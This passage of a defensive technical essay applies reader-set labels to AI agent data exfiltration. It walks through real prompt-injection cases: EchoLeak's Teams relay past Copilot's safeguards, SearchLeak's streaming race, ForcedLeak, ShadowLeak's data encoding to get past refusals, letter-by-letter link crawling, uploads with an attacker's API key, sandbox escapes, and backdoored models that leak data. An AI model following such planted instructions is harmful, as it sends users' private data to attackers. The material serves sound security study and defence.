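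This leaves a gap, because the mail and chat tools needed to pass only one of the two rules. Suppose Dana asks the agent to send Li a summary of the budget and the public web page. FIDES stores both in variables, and an isolated model writes the summary. The instructions planted on the page could make that model add a link containing the budget total. The link makes the reader check fail, but the message still goes out because the decision to send it came from Dana, which satisfies the trusted-action rule. Dana's request justifies letting Li read the summary, but not letting the attacker's server receive the budget total, so the check on automatically contacted servers should apply even when the trusted-action rule passes.

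A more precise remedy treats each URL as a separate sink. The outside server receives the URL, not the rest of the message, so the software can make two kinds of test:

- T ⊆ S(m), where S(m) is the reader set of the whole message;
- O(u) ⊆ S(u) for every URL u in U, where S(u) is the reader set of that URL.

The single audience derived earlier is safe but stricter than necessary. It would stop Dana's agent from sending Li a confidential summary with a link to a public news article, because the news site's operator isn't allowed to read the summary. The separate tests allow this message, since the summary goes only to Li and the news site receives only its own public address. This works only if the URL keeps its own label, for instance by being stored in a variable. If the model writes the URL after reading the budget, S(u) is {Dana, Li} and the URL fails its test.

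The three remedies have different effects on the links that Dana's agent might send:

| Link in the message to Li | Previews off | URLs removed | Each URL checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public article, with its address stored in a variable labelled as public | Li receives the link without a preview | Li receives no link | Li receives the link and a preview |
| Outside server, with the budget total in the address | the total leaks if Li clicks | nothing leaks | the software blocks the link |
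| Private file on a server run by Dana's company | Li receives the link without a preview | Li receives no link | Li receives the link if its reader set includes her and the server's operator |

The software often cannot determine O(u) in advance. An attacker can change a redirect after the check, or set up a server to respond differently to the checking software and the preview service. The cautious choice is to assume O(u) is everyone. The second test then passes only if S(u) is also everyone, which means the URL itself must be public.

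OpenAI's protection for ChatGPT can be understood as a direct test of that condition. OpenAI keeps an index of URLs found by a crawler, a program that explores public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. Before an agent automatically loads a URL, the software looks for the exact address in the index. If the address is there, the agent may load the page. Otherwise the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. An address that the crawler found is much less likely to contain the user's private data, whoever runs the server, although the choice of one public address over another can still reveal information.

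The index can also be used to allow harmless links that the reader check would block. If the model copies the address of a public article after reading the budget, the copy gets the label {Dana, Li}, but if the address is in the index, the software has grounds to treat it as public again. The agent's software would have to look up every URL in a chat message before sending it, because the chat service later requests the URL without consulting OpenAI's index. A link to a private company file would normally not be in the index, so the software would need a separate rule for the company's own servers or would have to ask Dana.

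## Images and links in the agent's answers

Dana's agent can also leak data through its answers to her. The answers appear in a chat window, usually a web page, and the software that displays them may fetch addresses they contain. Outside servers can then receive data from an answer, as they can through a link preview.

### How an image carries data out

Chat models usually write in markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and images. A markdown image has a short description and a URL. The chat program converts it into an image element on the page, and the browser immediately requests the URL to load the image.

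Suppose the agent has read the budget and a web page with planted instructions, and Dana asks for a summary:

1. The model writes the summary and adds an image. The image's URL names the attacker's server and contains the budget total.
2. The application passes the answer to Dana's browser, which creates the image element.
3. The browser requests the URL.
4. The attacker reads the total in the server's log.

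This leak happens without Dana clicking anything, and Dana may not notice it. Willison (2023) reported in April that Roman Samoilenko had demonstrated it in ChatGPT with a one-pixel image. The model can also encode the data first, so that the URL looks like the long random addresses many websites use.

A markdown link can contain the same URL, but the browser requests it only when Dana clicks. She can refuse, but she has little to go on because the page shows the link's text and not its address. Even the address may not reveal the data it carries. In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters that do not appear on screen. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, according to Rehberger.

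Image leaks were common in the first generation of chat products. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported such a leak, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat. In June 2024, GitHub stopped its chat from showing images from untrusted domains, as Willison noted at the time. Amazon instead stopped displaying links in its business assistant, Amazon Q.

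OpenAI took longer, releasing its first remedy in December 2023 after Rehberger reported the ChatGPT leak in early April. ChatGPT's web page began checking with an OpenAI server whether an image's URL was safe before displaying the image, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes. The phone apps lacked this check, as did the macOS app that OpenAI released in 2024. Rehberger exploited this by planting instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which the application adds to the context of later conversations. The app then sent those conversations to an outside server as they took place.

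### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers bypass four safeguards. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it retrieves related mail, files and chats and gives them to the model. An outsider could therefore put text into the model's context by emailing the employee. The outsider could not open Copilot, and Copilot could not send mail by itself, so any stolen data had to leave through the answer shown to the employee. Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, found the flaw, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how each safeguard failed.

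Microsoft first ran incoming text through a classifier, a model trained to detect planted instructions before they reach Copilot's model. The researchers' email resembled ordinary business mail, and the classifier let it through.

The next safeguard, link redaction, removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. The filter caught the usual markdown links, in which the URL directly follows the link text, but missed those that use a short tag to refer to a URL elsewhere in the text. The attacker could already obtain data if the employee clicked such a link.

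The filter was also supposed to cover images, but it missed the same alternative notation, so an answer could contain an image with an outside URL. The employee's browser would try to load the image without a click, as soon as the answer appeared.

The browser still refused to load the image because of the page's content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with the page. A CSP can list the domains from which the page may load images, and Copilot's list did not include the attacker's domain. The researchers therefore searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside URL on request. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that needed no action from the employee. The browser requested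 an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Teams server requested the attacker's URL, which contained the stolen data.

Teams acted as a relay. The CSP worked as designed, because the browser contacted only Microsoft, but a CSP doesn't restrict requests that servers make afterwards.

According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs built a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April, deployed it on its servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its account. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

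The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, has two official severity scores on the same ten-point scale. Microsoft scored it 9.3, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both rate the loss of confidentiality as high and treat the attack as easy to carry out over a network, with no account and no action by the victim. Unlike the NVD, Microsoft also recorded that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and had a small effect on data integrity. Microsoft's assessment seems better on the first point, since the data came from mailboxes and file stores that Copilot only reads.

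Rehberger had demonstrated leaks in many released products, including Copilot, before EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral give that research too little credit when they call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind and write that people had largely regarded earlier attacks as theoretical. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks needed the user to direct the assistant to a malicious document or limited what the attacker could take. In EchoLeak, the employee only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

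### SearchLeak

In July 2025, shortly after the fix, Microsoft (2025) said its defences against prompt injection included "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods", meaning blocking by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Cyber Security News named HTML images among the methods blocked. Eleven months later, the security firm Varonis showed that an HTML image could still carry data out of Copilot's search tool for businesses.

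The attack in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) only required the victim to click a link to Microsoft's own website. Copilot treated text in the link's query field as the victim's request, searched the victim's mailbox, and wrote an answer containing an image whose URL included the subject line of an email. A subject line can be enough to do harm, because many services put login codes there.

Microsoft had a safeguard for this. The application wrapped Copilot's output in a code block, which makes the browser show HTML as plain text instead of acting on it. But it added the wrapper only once Copilot had finished the answer, and the answer was streaming, which means the browser received and displayed it piece by piece while the model was still writing. The order of events was:

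1. The image's HTML arrived in the browser as part of the unfinished answer.
2. The browser created the image element and requested its URL.
3. Copilot finished, and the application wrapped the answer in a code block.

By then the data had gone. The wrapper removed the image from view and could not recall the request.

Copilot's CSP would have blocked a request straight to the attacker's server, so Varonis used a relay again. The policy allowed images from Bing, which can search for pictures similar to one at a given URL. The victim's browser sent Bing a request containing the attacker's URL, and Bing's server fetched that URL to analyse the supposed picture.

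Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia printed in his account of EchoLeak, so anyone who checked that list for other services that fetch outside addresses could have found the second relay a year earlier. Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical and fixed it on its servers. Nobody had reported an attack on real users, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*.

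### When a permitted domain belongs to someone else

A policy based on domains can fail even without a relay. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found a flaw they called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Companies use a Salesforce web form to collect enquiries from possible customers, called leads. Anyone can fill in the form, and according to Varonis its description field takes up to 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked Agentforce about a lead whose description contained planted instructions, the agent put the leads' email addresses into an image URL.

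The image came from a domain on Salesforce's list of permitted sources. Salesforce had let the domain's registration expire without removing it from the list, and the researchers registered it themselves (Willison, 2025). Because the policy still allowed the domain, the browser sent the data there.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and introduced stricter controls on 8 September. The findings became public on 25 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* gives the severity as 9.4. Salesforce recovered the domain and began checking the URLs in its agents' output against a list of trusted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). Recovering the domain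 closed this route. The new check covers more kinds of output than the CSP did, but someone at Salesforce still has to remove each domain from the list when the company gives it up.

An attacker may not need to acquire a domain. In January 2026 Willison described a leak in Superhuman, an email program whose CSP allowed images from the Google Docs domain. Google Forms, a survey tool, uses the same domain and can save answers included in a URL. The attacker created a form, and the image request submitted data from the victim's mail to it. Google didn't forward the request, but the attacker read the data in the form's responses.

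### What the reader check gives for these requests

None of these products compared reader sets before loading an image, but their data had identifiable readers, so we can work out what the check would have returned. The check is the same one used for URLs in chat messages, O(u) ⊆ S(u). The table shows the result for two estimates of the audience, one based on the domain name in the URL and one that includes everyone who actually received the data. Both count the company that hosts the private data as a permitted reader.

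| Case | Reader set S(u) of the URL | Audience judged by domain name | Actual audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | the user, OpenAI | the attacker: blocked | the attacker: blocked |
| EchoLeak | the employee, Microsoft | Microsoft: allowed | Microsoft, the attacker: blocked |
| SearchLeak | the employee, Microsoft | Microsoft: allowed | Microsoft, the attacker: blocked |
| ForcedLeak | employees with access to the leads, Salesforce | Salesforce: allowed | the domain's new owner: blocked |
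| Superhuman | the mailbox's owner, the companies hosting the mail | Google: allowed if Google hosts the mail | Google, the form's owner: blocked |

The reader set for EchoLeak needs a short calculation, because the attacker wrote one of the emails in the context. That email's own reader set is {employee, attacker}. Suppose the confidential file has the reader set {employee, colleague}. Leaving out Microsoft, which belongs to both sets, the join is

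{employee, attacker} ∩ {employee, colleague} = {employee}.

Sending the email therefore gives the attacker no permission to receive what the model writes afterwards.

A reader check works less well when it takes the audience from the URL's domain. It makes the same mistakes as the CSP and would have missed every case after 2023 in the table, except Superhuman where another company hosted the mail.

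Varonis advises companies to review their lists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. This is worth doing but hard to do completely. Copilot's list in 2025 had nearly thirty different entries, several of which covered every subdomain of a large service, and Microsoft could later add a feature that fetches such addresses to any of those services. Setting O(u) to everyone, the cautious choice for links in messages, also works here. All five requests then fail because their URLs contain private data, and nobody has to know in advance that Teams or Bing can act as a relay.

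Ravia instead recommends safeguards that detect the underlying fault while the assistant runs. He calls this fault an LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data that the source should not have access to. But an assistant often has good reason to combine an outsider's email with internal files, for instance when Dana asks whether a supplier's offer fits the budget. A detector has to distinguish such a request from an attack. The reader check lets the model combine the email and the files, and restricts only who receives the result.

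### Checking the answer before the browser draws it

Most label-tracking systems for agents enforce their policies on tool calls, as Kolluri and colleagues describe, so they do not check answers. An answer is not a tool call, so the browser requests any image in it after the last check has run. Archestra's *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* describes the chat interface as the exfiltration channel.

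A log of tool calls from an EchoLeak attack would contain only searches and reads that the employee was entitled to make, and blocking those reads would stop Copilot from doing its job. The developer instead has to treat displaying an answer as a sink and test the text and each URL that the display will load separately, as for a chat message. The text of Dana's summary passes because she belongs to its reader set, but the image URL containing the budget total fails, so the application can show her the summary without the image.

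Both tests have to finish before the browser receives an image element, because creating the element starts the request. The simplest design holds back the whole answer until the model has finished and the software has tested every URL, but Dana then waits longer for the first words. A better design streams the text as usual and leaves a blank space for each image until its URL has passed. Varonis similarly advises that applications sanitise streamed output when they render it, not afterwards.

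A filter that searches the model's text for links has to anticipate every way of writing one, and Copilot's link redaction failed because it did not. A check that runs after the software has interpreted the markdown and HTML avoids this problem, because by then every image is the same kind of element with a single address, however the model wrote it.

If the check runs in the browser or app, the developer has to include it in every version of the product. OpenAI's first fix protected ChatGPT's web page but left its other apps exposed for months. A check on the server covers all versions, but only if the server interprets the markdown exactly as each app does. The server can avoid a mismatch by converting the answer into finished text and images, so the apps don't need to interpret the model's markdown. A strict CSP is still worth keeping as a backup to either design. In EchoLeak, the CSP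 blocked the direct request, and the attack would have needed a click from the user if the researchers had not found a relay.

### Harmless pictures and useful links

The reader check also blocks pictures that would leak nothing. Suppose Dana's agent has read the budget and Omar's mail, and she asks it to compare two projectors and show a photograph of each. The photographs are on a public website, but the model writes their URLs after reading the private documents, so the URLs get the label {Dana, Li} and the check blocks both pictures.

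As with links in chat messages, the remedy is to store each URL in a variable with the page's own label. The application inserts the stored URL when it draws the picture, and the URL passes the check, although the model's choice of picture can still reveal something. If the model adds even a few characters to the URL, the result is new text and takes the context label again.

The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues published would not do this reliably. Once the context is untrusted and limited to {Dana, Li}, adding an untrusted public page doesn't make the context's label any stricter, so FIDES shows the page to the model directly instead of storing it in a variable. If the model then copies a photograph's address into its answer, the copy loses the public label. A developer who wants pictures in answers would have to store image addresses in variables whatever the context's label.

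Archestra, which sells security software for agents, instead recommends a proxy server that fetches every image on the user's behalf. The proxy removes the query string (the part of a URL after the question mark), refuses redirects and contacts only listed domains. Removing the query string would have disabled both Copilot relays, because Teams and Bing took the attacker's address from it, and would have stripped the email addresses from the ForcedLeak request. But a URL can also carry data before the question mark, so an attacker who controlled a listed domain could still receive it. The proxy would also break harmless images whose URLs need a query string.

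Blocking images hurts some products more than others. An assistant that summarises mail and budgets rarely needs images from outside servers, and images on the company's own server can still be shown if the server's operator is a permitted reader and the server does not act as a relay. A shopping or travel assistant needs outside images much more often, so storing image addresses in variables is worth the extra work.

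Links are harder to give up than images, because people use them to check an assistant's sources. The application can add many of these links itself, since it already has the address of every page and document it retrieved. It can list them under the answer with their own labels instead of relying on the model to write them. If the model writes a link that fails the check, the application can ask the user before opening it, which is impossible for an image that loads automatically. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI has not verified the link and that it may contain information from the conversation. The user can then copy the link or open it anyway.

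Such a warning is useful only if the user can tell what the link would send. In the 2024 Copilot flaw, the data was invisible on screen, so displaying the link's address would not have helped. The application should reveal hidden characters and, where it can, name the private documents whose labels the link carries. Dana could then see that a link to a projector shop would also send text derived from her budget, and decline to open it.

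## Web requests, searches and code

Many agents ask for user approval before a tool writes but not before it reads. Fetching a web page counts as reading, but the request the agent sends can contain anything in the model's context. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, found one whose fetch tool needed no approval. By default, that agent's context held details of the developer's system and the contents of open files. An attacker could make the agent put all of this into a URL, and could get other files by making the agent open them first.

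### What each request reveals

Three kinds of request that look like reading have different audiences:

| Request | What it sends | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Page fetch | the full URL | the operators of the server and of any server it redirects to |
| Web search | the query | the search company and any company to which it forwards the query |
| Name lookup | the host name | the operators of the resolver and of the domain's name server |

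Suppose Dana asks whether the budget covers a second contractor, and the agent searches for contractors who cost less than the remaining sum. The search company now has a figure from the budget. If the agent's maker buys its search results from another company, both the maker and that company have the figure. The websites in the results normally don't receive the query, and an outsider who planted instructions can't read a large search engine's logs. Searching is therefore a poor way to steal data, unless the attacker runs the site or tool that answers the search. But the search company is outside the budget's reader set, so the reader check blocks the query. Dana's company can accept the search company as a reader of some data, as it did with the operator of its chat service.

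Before a computer can request a page from a server by name, it needs the server's numeric address, which it gets from the domain name system (DNS). The computer asks a resolver, often one that its internet provider runs, and the resolver asks a name server that the domain's owner has chosen. If the host name starts with the budget total and ends with the attacker's domain, the attacker's name server receives the total, even if a firewall blocks the later connection to the website.

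Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes such a leak in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Planted instructions could make the agent run commands without the developer's approval and send secret keys from the developer's machine in DNS requests. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, in early June 2025. A reader check applied only to page fetches would have missed the leak, because the agent didn't need to fetch a page.

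### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025, reads web pages and documents and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* showed that a single email could make Deep Research send personal data from a user's mailbox to an attacker.

Radware, a security firm, tested a setup in which the user had given Deep Research access to both Gmail and web search. The mailbox contained a personnel email with an employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker with planted instructions. The leak took four steps:

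1. The user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail for information about a new employee.
2. The agent read both emails.
3. The agent opened a URL on the attacker's server, with the name and address encoded in it.
4. The attacker read the data from the server's log.

The user clicked nothing, and nothing on the screen revealed the request.

The researchers needed many attempts. The model refused direct instructions to send the data, and at one stage it searched for the attacker's address instead of opening it. Other restrictions blocked some requests unpredictably. Even when a request went through, the model would not put personal data in the URL until the researchers had it encode the data first. Radware says this worked because the software that sent the request then received only a harmless-looking string. These safeguards all depended on how the request or the data looked, and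 no fixed rule limited where text from the mailbox could go.

Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time "in repeated tests". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints the first part of an email that Radware published and gives a 50% success rate with the same user request. Neither source gives the number of runs. Radware had several working versions of the email, so the two figures may describe different versions. The attack is practical at either rate, since an attacker can send the email to many people.

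In ShadowLeak, the request left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitors its own network, computers and browsers would have recorded only its employee's ordinary connection to ChatGPT. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request. A reader check against leaks like ShadowLeak has to run on the provider's servers, where the customer can't install or inspect it.

OpenAI was already checking image URLs in ChatGPT's answers, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open. The attacker could therefore use any server. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

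The reader check would have blocked the request. As in EchoLeak, sending an email doesn't give the attacker permission to read what the model writes afterwards, and encoding the text doesn't change its label.

The same check would also block most of what makes Deep Research useful with a mailbox, because once the agent has read private mail, every search query and new URL it writes carries the mail's label. A developer can reduce the problem by having the agent search the web before it opens the mail. This works if Dana asks how a supplier's quote compares with market prices and names the product herself. If only the mail names the product, the agent can't search for it without revealing something from the mail.

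The personal version of Microsoft Copilot later had a similar flaw, known as CoSnitch. Varonis showed that Copilot could put data from connected accounts into a web request of its own, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo*. The process could continue after the user closed the browser tab, because later steps ran on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026, and Varonis found no evidence of real attacks.

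### Why inspecting the traffic is not enough

*Silent Egress* (2026) measured how often an agent made an unwanted request when it automatically previewed a malicious URL. In a test run entirely on local machines, the agent did so about 89% of the time. Checks on the text of the agent's answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the answer looked normal. Network traffic records were much more informative and produced no false alarms in the control runs.

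A filter that inspects each request separately can still miss data that the agent splits over several requests, although splitting reduced the paper's leak measure, Leak@1, by 73%. Splitting doesn't affect labels, because each piece of the budget, even a single digit, has the budget's reader set.

The attacker may also have tampered with the model itself. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model before others download it. The models hid private data in searches and web requests that were relevant to the user's task. The researchers tried three kinds of protection, including the filtering programs NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, and none stopped the leak.

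A backdoor also defeats the trusted-action rule, because the first harmful request can come from a context that contains only trusted data, and the decision to make it then counts as trusted. The reader check is unaffected because it uses only the outgoing data's label and the audience. A policy that allows any request passing either rule would let this one through, which is a reason to require the reader check for every web request.

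*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* proposes a check, close to label tracking, that flags any argument derived from the session's stored data, even if the request looks like an ordinary search. It also suggests requiring explicit permission before an agent can both read private memory and send a network request in the same run.

### Fetching only known URLs

OpenAI lets an agent automatically load a URL only if it is in an independent index, a rule that doesn't need labels. The rule blocks the ShadowLeak request because no crawler would have found a URL that contains the encoded name and address. OpenAI calls its safeguard Safe Url and applies it to searches as well as page visits in Deep Research.

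The index omits some harmless addresses because some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and OpenAI then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. A URL that the user types into the chat counts as safe for that session, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The same post warns that an attacker with enough indexed pages could assign one to each letter and spell out data through the order of the visits. Refusing to fetch the same URL twice in a session would make this harder. The post also warns that some of OpenAI's own developers may not apply the safeguard to new features, as happened with the first image check.

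According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct URLs and may fetch only those that the user provided or that earlier searches and fetches returned. The documentation warns that some risk of exfiltration remains, and suggests restricting the tool to certain domains or turning it off when data is sensitive.

The rule's weak point was that it allowed URLs from earlier fetches. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack by Ayush Paul on the Claude chat app, which can draw on memories of a user's past conversations. Paul built a site whose pages listed links, one for each letter, to more pages of the same kind. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. The rule allowed each request because the URL had appeared on a page Claude had already fetched. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had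 fetched.

An index that a crawler builds independently is harder to manipulate in this way, because an attacker can't add a URL to it during the conversation and has to wait for the crawler to find the page.

FIDES gives a tool's result the join of the labels of the call and its arguments, which would have stopped Paul's attack after the first page. If the model has read the user's memories, its request for that page has the label {user}. The returned page and its links get the same label. A request for one of those links would then disclose {user} data to the attacker, so the reader check would block it. The same rule would prevent the agent from browsing from page to page on a legitimate site. Anthropic's fix has the same limitation, though it still lets the agent open addresses from search results.

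Anthropic's rule can also fail when developers use the tool in their own products. The rule accepts URLs from user messages, but many applications paste emails or documents into those messages. Willison pointed out in 2025 that the rule can then treat a stranger's URL as one the user supplied.

### An allowed site and the attacker's account

A list of allowed sites can fail to prevent exfiltration even when the companies on it are trustworthy. Google's coding tool Antigravity let its browser visit only listed domains, but in November 2025 Willison noted that the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

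Anthropic's own domain caused a similar problem in Claude. Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. By default, the code could contact only a short list of domains, most of which supplied software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads.

In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed how an attacker could use that function. A malicious document made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file in the sandbox and run code that uploaded it. The code contained the attacker's API key, a secret string that identifies an Anthropic account, so the file went to the attacker's account, where they could open it. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, far more than a URL.

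Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. On 30 October it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and it had closed the report by mistake. The route was still open in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in Anthropic's new agent for office work. The agent uploaded a loan document with partial social security numbers without needing anyone's approval. Oasis Security later found the same route in Claude's default sandbox. VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reported that when Oasis's findings came out, Anthropic had fixed the planted-instruction flaw that Oasis used but was still working on the remaining issues.

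A domain list can't distinguish an upload to the user's account from an upload to the attacker's, because both go to the same server. The audience has to come from the account. Let k be the API key in the request and A(k) the people who can open files in the account that k belongs to. The audience of the upload is

R = A(k) ∪ {Anthropic}.

If Dana uses Claude to work on a private file whose reader set is {Dana, Anthropic}, an upload with her own key has R = {Dana, Anthropic} and passes the check. An upload with the attacker's key has R = {attacker, Anthropic}, so the check blocks it.

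The software at the sandbox's edge has to check whose key a request contains. A firewall that can read only the domain can't do this, because encryption hides the key. Rehberger suggests that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A proxy could enforce this by removing any key from the request and inserting the user's own, so that the code can't choose the account.

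### Turning off live access

The strictest restriction is to block all live requests, and ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode comes close. When the agent browses, it reads only saved copies of pages, and no live requests leave OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The mode also disables Deep Research and the agent mode, and it stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Search results may be missing or out of date.

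Lockdown Mode doesn't cover everything that can send data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company workspaces, administrators still choose which connected apps are available. OpenAI advises them to allow an app to write only if they are confident that only people they trust will see the result. Administrators apply this audience test once, when setting up the app, whereas the reader check applies it to each piece of data.

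The common restrictions and the reader check catch different leaks:

| Restriction | A leak it stops that the reader check can miss | A leak the reader check stops that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed sites | a secret key, wrongly labelled public, sent to an unlisted server | a file uploaded to the attacker's account on an allowed site |
| Only known public URLs | the same key in a URL that the model has written | private text in a message to someone who may not read it |
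| No live requests | data spelled out through the order of page visits | Dana's summary mailed to Omar |

Network restrictions work even when labels are wrong, so they are a good backup. If they prevent the agent from contacting an attacker's server, they also block new instructions from pages on that server. The reader check is more useful for work inside a company. It can let the agent fetch a page from Dana's own company whose URL contains a private project name, provided the server's operator may read the name. OpenAI's index normally wouldn't include that URL, and an agent without network access couldn't fetch it.

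### Code that gets out of its sandbox

If a sandbox really has no network access, running code in it discloses nothing to outsiders. The audience R is empty, so R ⊆ S holds for any reader set S, and the agent may run code on any private file. Two 2026 flaws in Microsoft's assistants show what happens when that estimate of R is wrong.

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for work with a user's mail and files, ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to block the network. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a way around the block. The user found a Skill (a package of instructions and scripts) online and asked the agent to compare two documents with it. One script produced the comparison and also contacted the attacker's server. The server sent commands, the sandbox ran them, and the results went back to the attacker.

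The code could also reach the user's Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history through services connected to the agent. The stop button ended the agent's turn but left background processes running, so the attacker could continue. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

The other flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could make Copilot run code that escaped its sandbox and opened a two-way connection to the attacker. The attacker then typed requests, read Copilot's complete answers and decided what to ask next. The user saw only a harmless reply about the document.

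Microsoft had a safeguard that checked the apparent purpose of code before Copilot ran it, but the researchers could disguise that purpose. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine running it did, as Lahav explained at a briefing reported in Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. Code that escaped to that machine could contact the attacker. Lahav's employer, the security firm Rubrik, reported the flaw (CVE-2026-32193) in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April.

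A two-way connection makes the attacker far more effective. The ShadowLeak email had to specify in advance what the agent should look for, and the attacker learned nothing about the rest of the mailbox. With ChatMate, the attacker could ask which documents contained passwords and then request them. Lahav acknowledges that others had already shown an attacker's server adapting its instructions to Copilot's replies. The earlier attack by Varonis used internet access that Copilot was meant to have, whereas ChatMate created its own access.

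A two-way connection from the sandbox can also bypass the labels. In FIDES, everything the model reads passes through the planner, which updates the context label. In Copilot Cowork, the attacker sent commands directly to the sandbox, which returned the results directly to the attacker. A planner that checked only the agent's tool calls would have approved the one call that ran the script and checked none of the later traffic.

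### Labelling code as a single step

Nobody can easily tell which inputs affected which outputs of a program that a model has just written or a user has downloaded. The safe default, as with the model itself, is to treat the whole run as a single step and assume that every input affected every output.

Let p be the program's text and x₁, …, xₙ everything it can read, including files, arguments and replies from connected services. The label of the run is

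L = S(p) ∩ S(x₁) ∩ … ∩ S(xₙ).

Every file and result that the program produces gets the reader set L, and any connection it makes must have an audience R ⊆ L. The program's text needs a label too, because a model that has read the budget could write the total into the code. The output is untrusted if the program or any of its inputs is untrusted.

Suppose Dana's agent writes a program to forecast spending. The agent hasn't read anything private yet, so the program is public, and L starts as everyone. The program can download the software packages it needs. The agent then adds the budget to the sandbox, and L becomes {Dana, Li, Priya}. The sandbox then blocks further downloads, because the package site's operator isn't in the set. The finished forecast can go to Priya. If the program had also read Omar's mail, L would be {Dana, Li}, even if the forecast used nothing from the mail.

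Denning described this method for running processes in 1976. It requires no knowledge of what happens inside the program, but it does require control over all of the program's inputs and outputs. The sandbox must send all network traffic, including name lookups, through software that the program can't change. Calls to connected services must take the same route, since each reply may shrink L and each request may disclose data. Code in Copilot Cowork could read the user's mail during the run, so a label based only on the files present at the start would have been wrong.

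The label must also last as long as the sandbox does. Even if the agent deletes the budget, a copy may remain in another file or in the memory of a background process, so the software can reset L to everyone only by destroying the sandbox and starting a new one. Using a new sandbox for each task, with only the files that task needs, also prevents one task's documents from restricting the results of the next.

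These measures don't help if the program escapes from the sandbox, as it did in ChatMate, because its requests then bypass the software that checks L. The machine running the sandbox therefore needs its own network block, with any permitted traffic going through a separate machine that checks L.

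## Emails, chat messages and shared documents

When Dana's agent writes to a person, the software can identify most of the recipients from the address line, which is easier than working out who receives a web request. The harder problem is that the reader check passes only data the recipient already has permission to read, but people usually write to tell someone something new.

### Forwarding mail to an outsider

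Costa and colleagues introduce FIDES with an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker sent one of those emails and planted instructions in it for the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

Suppose this happens to Dana, and the top message is from Omar, with the reader set {Dana, Omar, Li}. The audience of the outgoing mail is {attacker}, so the reader check fails. If the model has read the attacker's mail, the trusted-action rule also fails, and the software blocks the message even under a policy where passing either rule is enough. If the top message is the attacker's own, its reader set is {Dana, attacker}, so the agent may send it back to him, and he receives only what he wrote.

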